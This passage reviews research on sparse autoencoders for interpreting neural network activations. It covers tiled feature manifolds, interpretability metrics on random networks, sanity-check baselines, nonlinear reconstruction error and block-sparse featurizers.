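Here h_i accounts for how often latent i is active, and J_ij measures the direct link between latents i and j, given the states of the others. Latents in a group are active together under capture, so their links are positive, while under shattering they exclude one another, so their links are negative. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative links. A strong link of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same manifold.

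These links and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the groups most clearly in a comparison of five measures, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. The comparison used only nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures. When applied to a whole SAE, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected group for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear.

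They also argue that tiling does not make SAEs useless. If the reconstruction is accurate, the latents must still contain the geometry of the activations, even when each one is misleading by itself. Their comparison of different SAEs supports this. The learned directions varied a lot between SAEs, but the positions that the latents jointly assigned to points on a given manifold agreed closely.

The defence is right to the extent that the SAE reconstructs the curve in question accurately. An SAE that explains 85% of the total variance could miss a curve that accounts for 1% of it. The defence also implies that a good reconstruction can't be evidence for linearity, since an accurate SAE preserves any arrangement, including the product code.

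### Interpretable latents from random networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by asking a language model to explain each latent from examples of text that activates it. A model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights.

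In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the score was near chance. This suggests that SAEs find interpretable latents in an ordinary random network because each token always starts from the same vector, so an SAE can find a direction for it even though the network has learned nothing. However, latents from random networks tended to respond to just one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract the latents are, as well as how easy they are to explain.

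Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they froze either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

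Training can still change the directions substantially in the baseline with a cosine of 0.8. A direction can meet that limit and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its random starting direction that training favours, whereas two random directions would have a cosine near 0. But the standard scores evidently change little when an SAE's directions are far from the ones that full training would choose.

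Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data that satisfied the SAEs' assumptions exactly. Each vector was a sum of about 20 directions, with positive strengths, chosen from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had the right number of latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions, but another kind recovered only three directions. An SAE's failure to find a feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature isn't linear.

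### What the reconstruction leaves out

If some features aren't directions, they might appear in the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error, h − ĥ, in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map from h to the error and called the part that the map doesn't predict "nonlinear error".

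The linear map typically predicted about half of the error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, wider SAEs with the same number of active latents had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. If that trend continues, making SAEs wider will not remove the nonlinear error. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Engels, Smith and Tegmark concluded that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer undiscovered linear features than the linear error does.

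Non-linear error can arise even when every feature is a single direction, because an SAE is itself non-linear. Suppose a latent fires only when its feature's strength is above 0.3. The error then equals the feature's strength up to 0.3 and is zero above that, which is not a linear function of the strength. A better method of choosing latents reduced the total error but left the non-linear part almost unchanged, so poor encoders are probably not its main cause.

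Tiling is another possible cause. When 16 directions tile the circle, the best linear map predicts only 1.3% of the error's variance, because the error changes direction within every tile. Nearly all of the error would count as nonlinear, even though the circle lies in a plane and four directions could describe it exactly.

The same paper reports one result in favour of linearity, which is that a linear function of h predicts the squared length ‖h‖² almost perfectly. We would expect this if h is a sum of perpendicular features that are each either absent or present at a fixed strength c. Each present feature then adds c² to the squared length, which is c times its strength, and a linear function of h can compute that strength. But other codes also give this result. In the product code, for example, every vector has the same length, so a constant predicts ‖h‖² exactly.

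### Blocks instead of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of autoencoder as a hypothesis about how activations arise. Its block-sparse featurizers learn small groups of directions and select whole groups at a time. Within a selected group, each direction's strength can be positive or negative, so two directions are enough to represent a circle.

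On artificial sums of curved and one-dimensional features, single blocks reconstructed individual features with an R² of 0.93–0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. This advantage is unsurprising because the data was generated from the model that the method assumes. Fel and colleagues made a more informative comparison on DINOv3, an image model, by counting the bits needed to describe the activations, including the strengths. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the block features usually had two to four dimensions. Comparing description lengths is a fairer test of the two hypotheses than checking whether either method finds something interpretable.

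*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that training may split a curve across blocks even when one block has room for all of it. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) proposes a new selection rule because the original blocks also tended to split features. Block methods still assume that features add up and that each lies in a small flat subspace. On the product code, a single block of two directions would reconstruct all four points perfectly without separating *a* from *b*.
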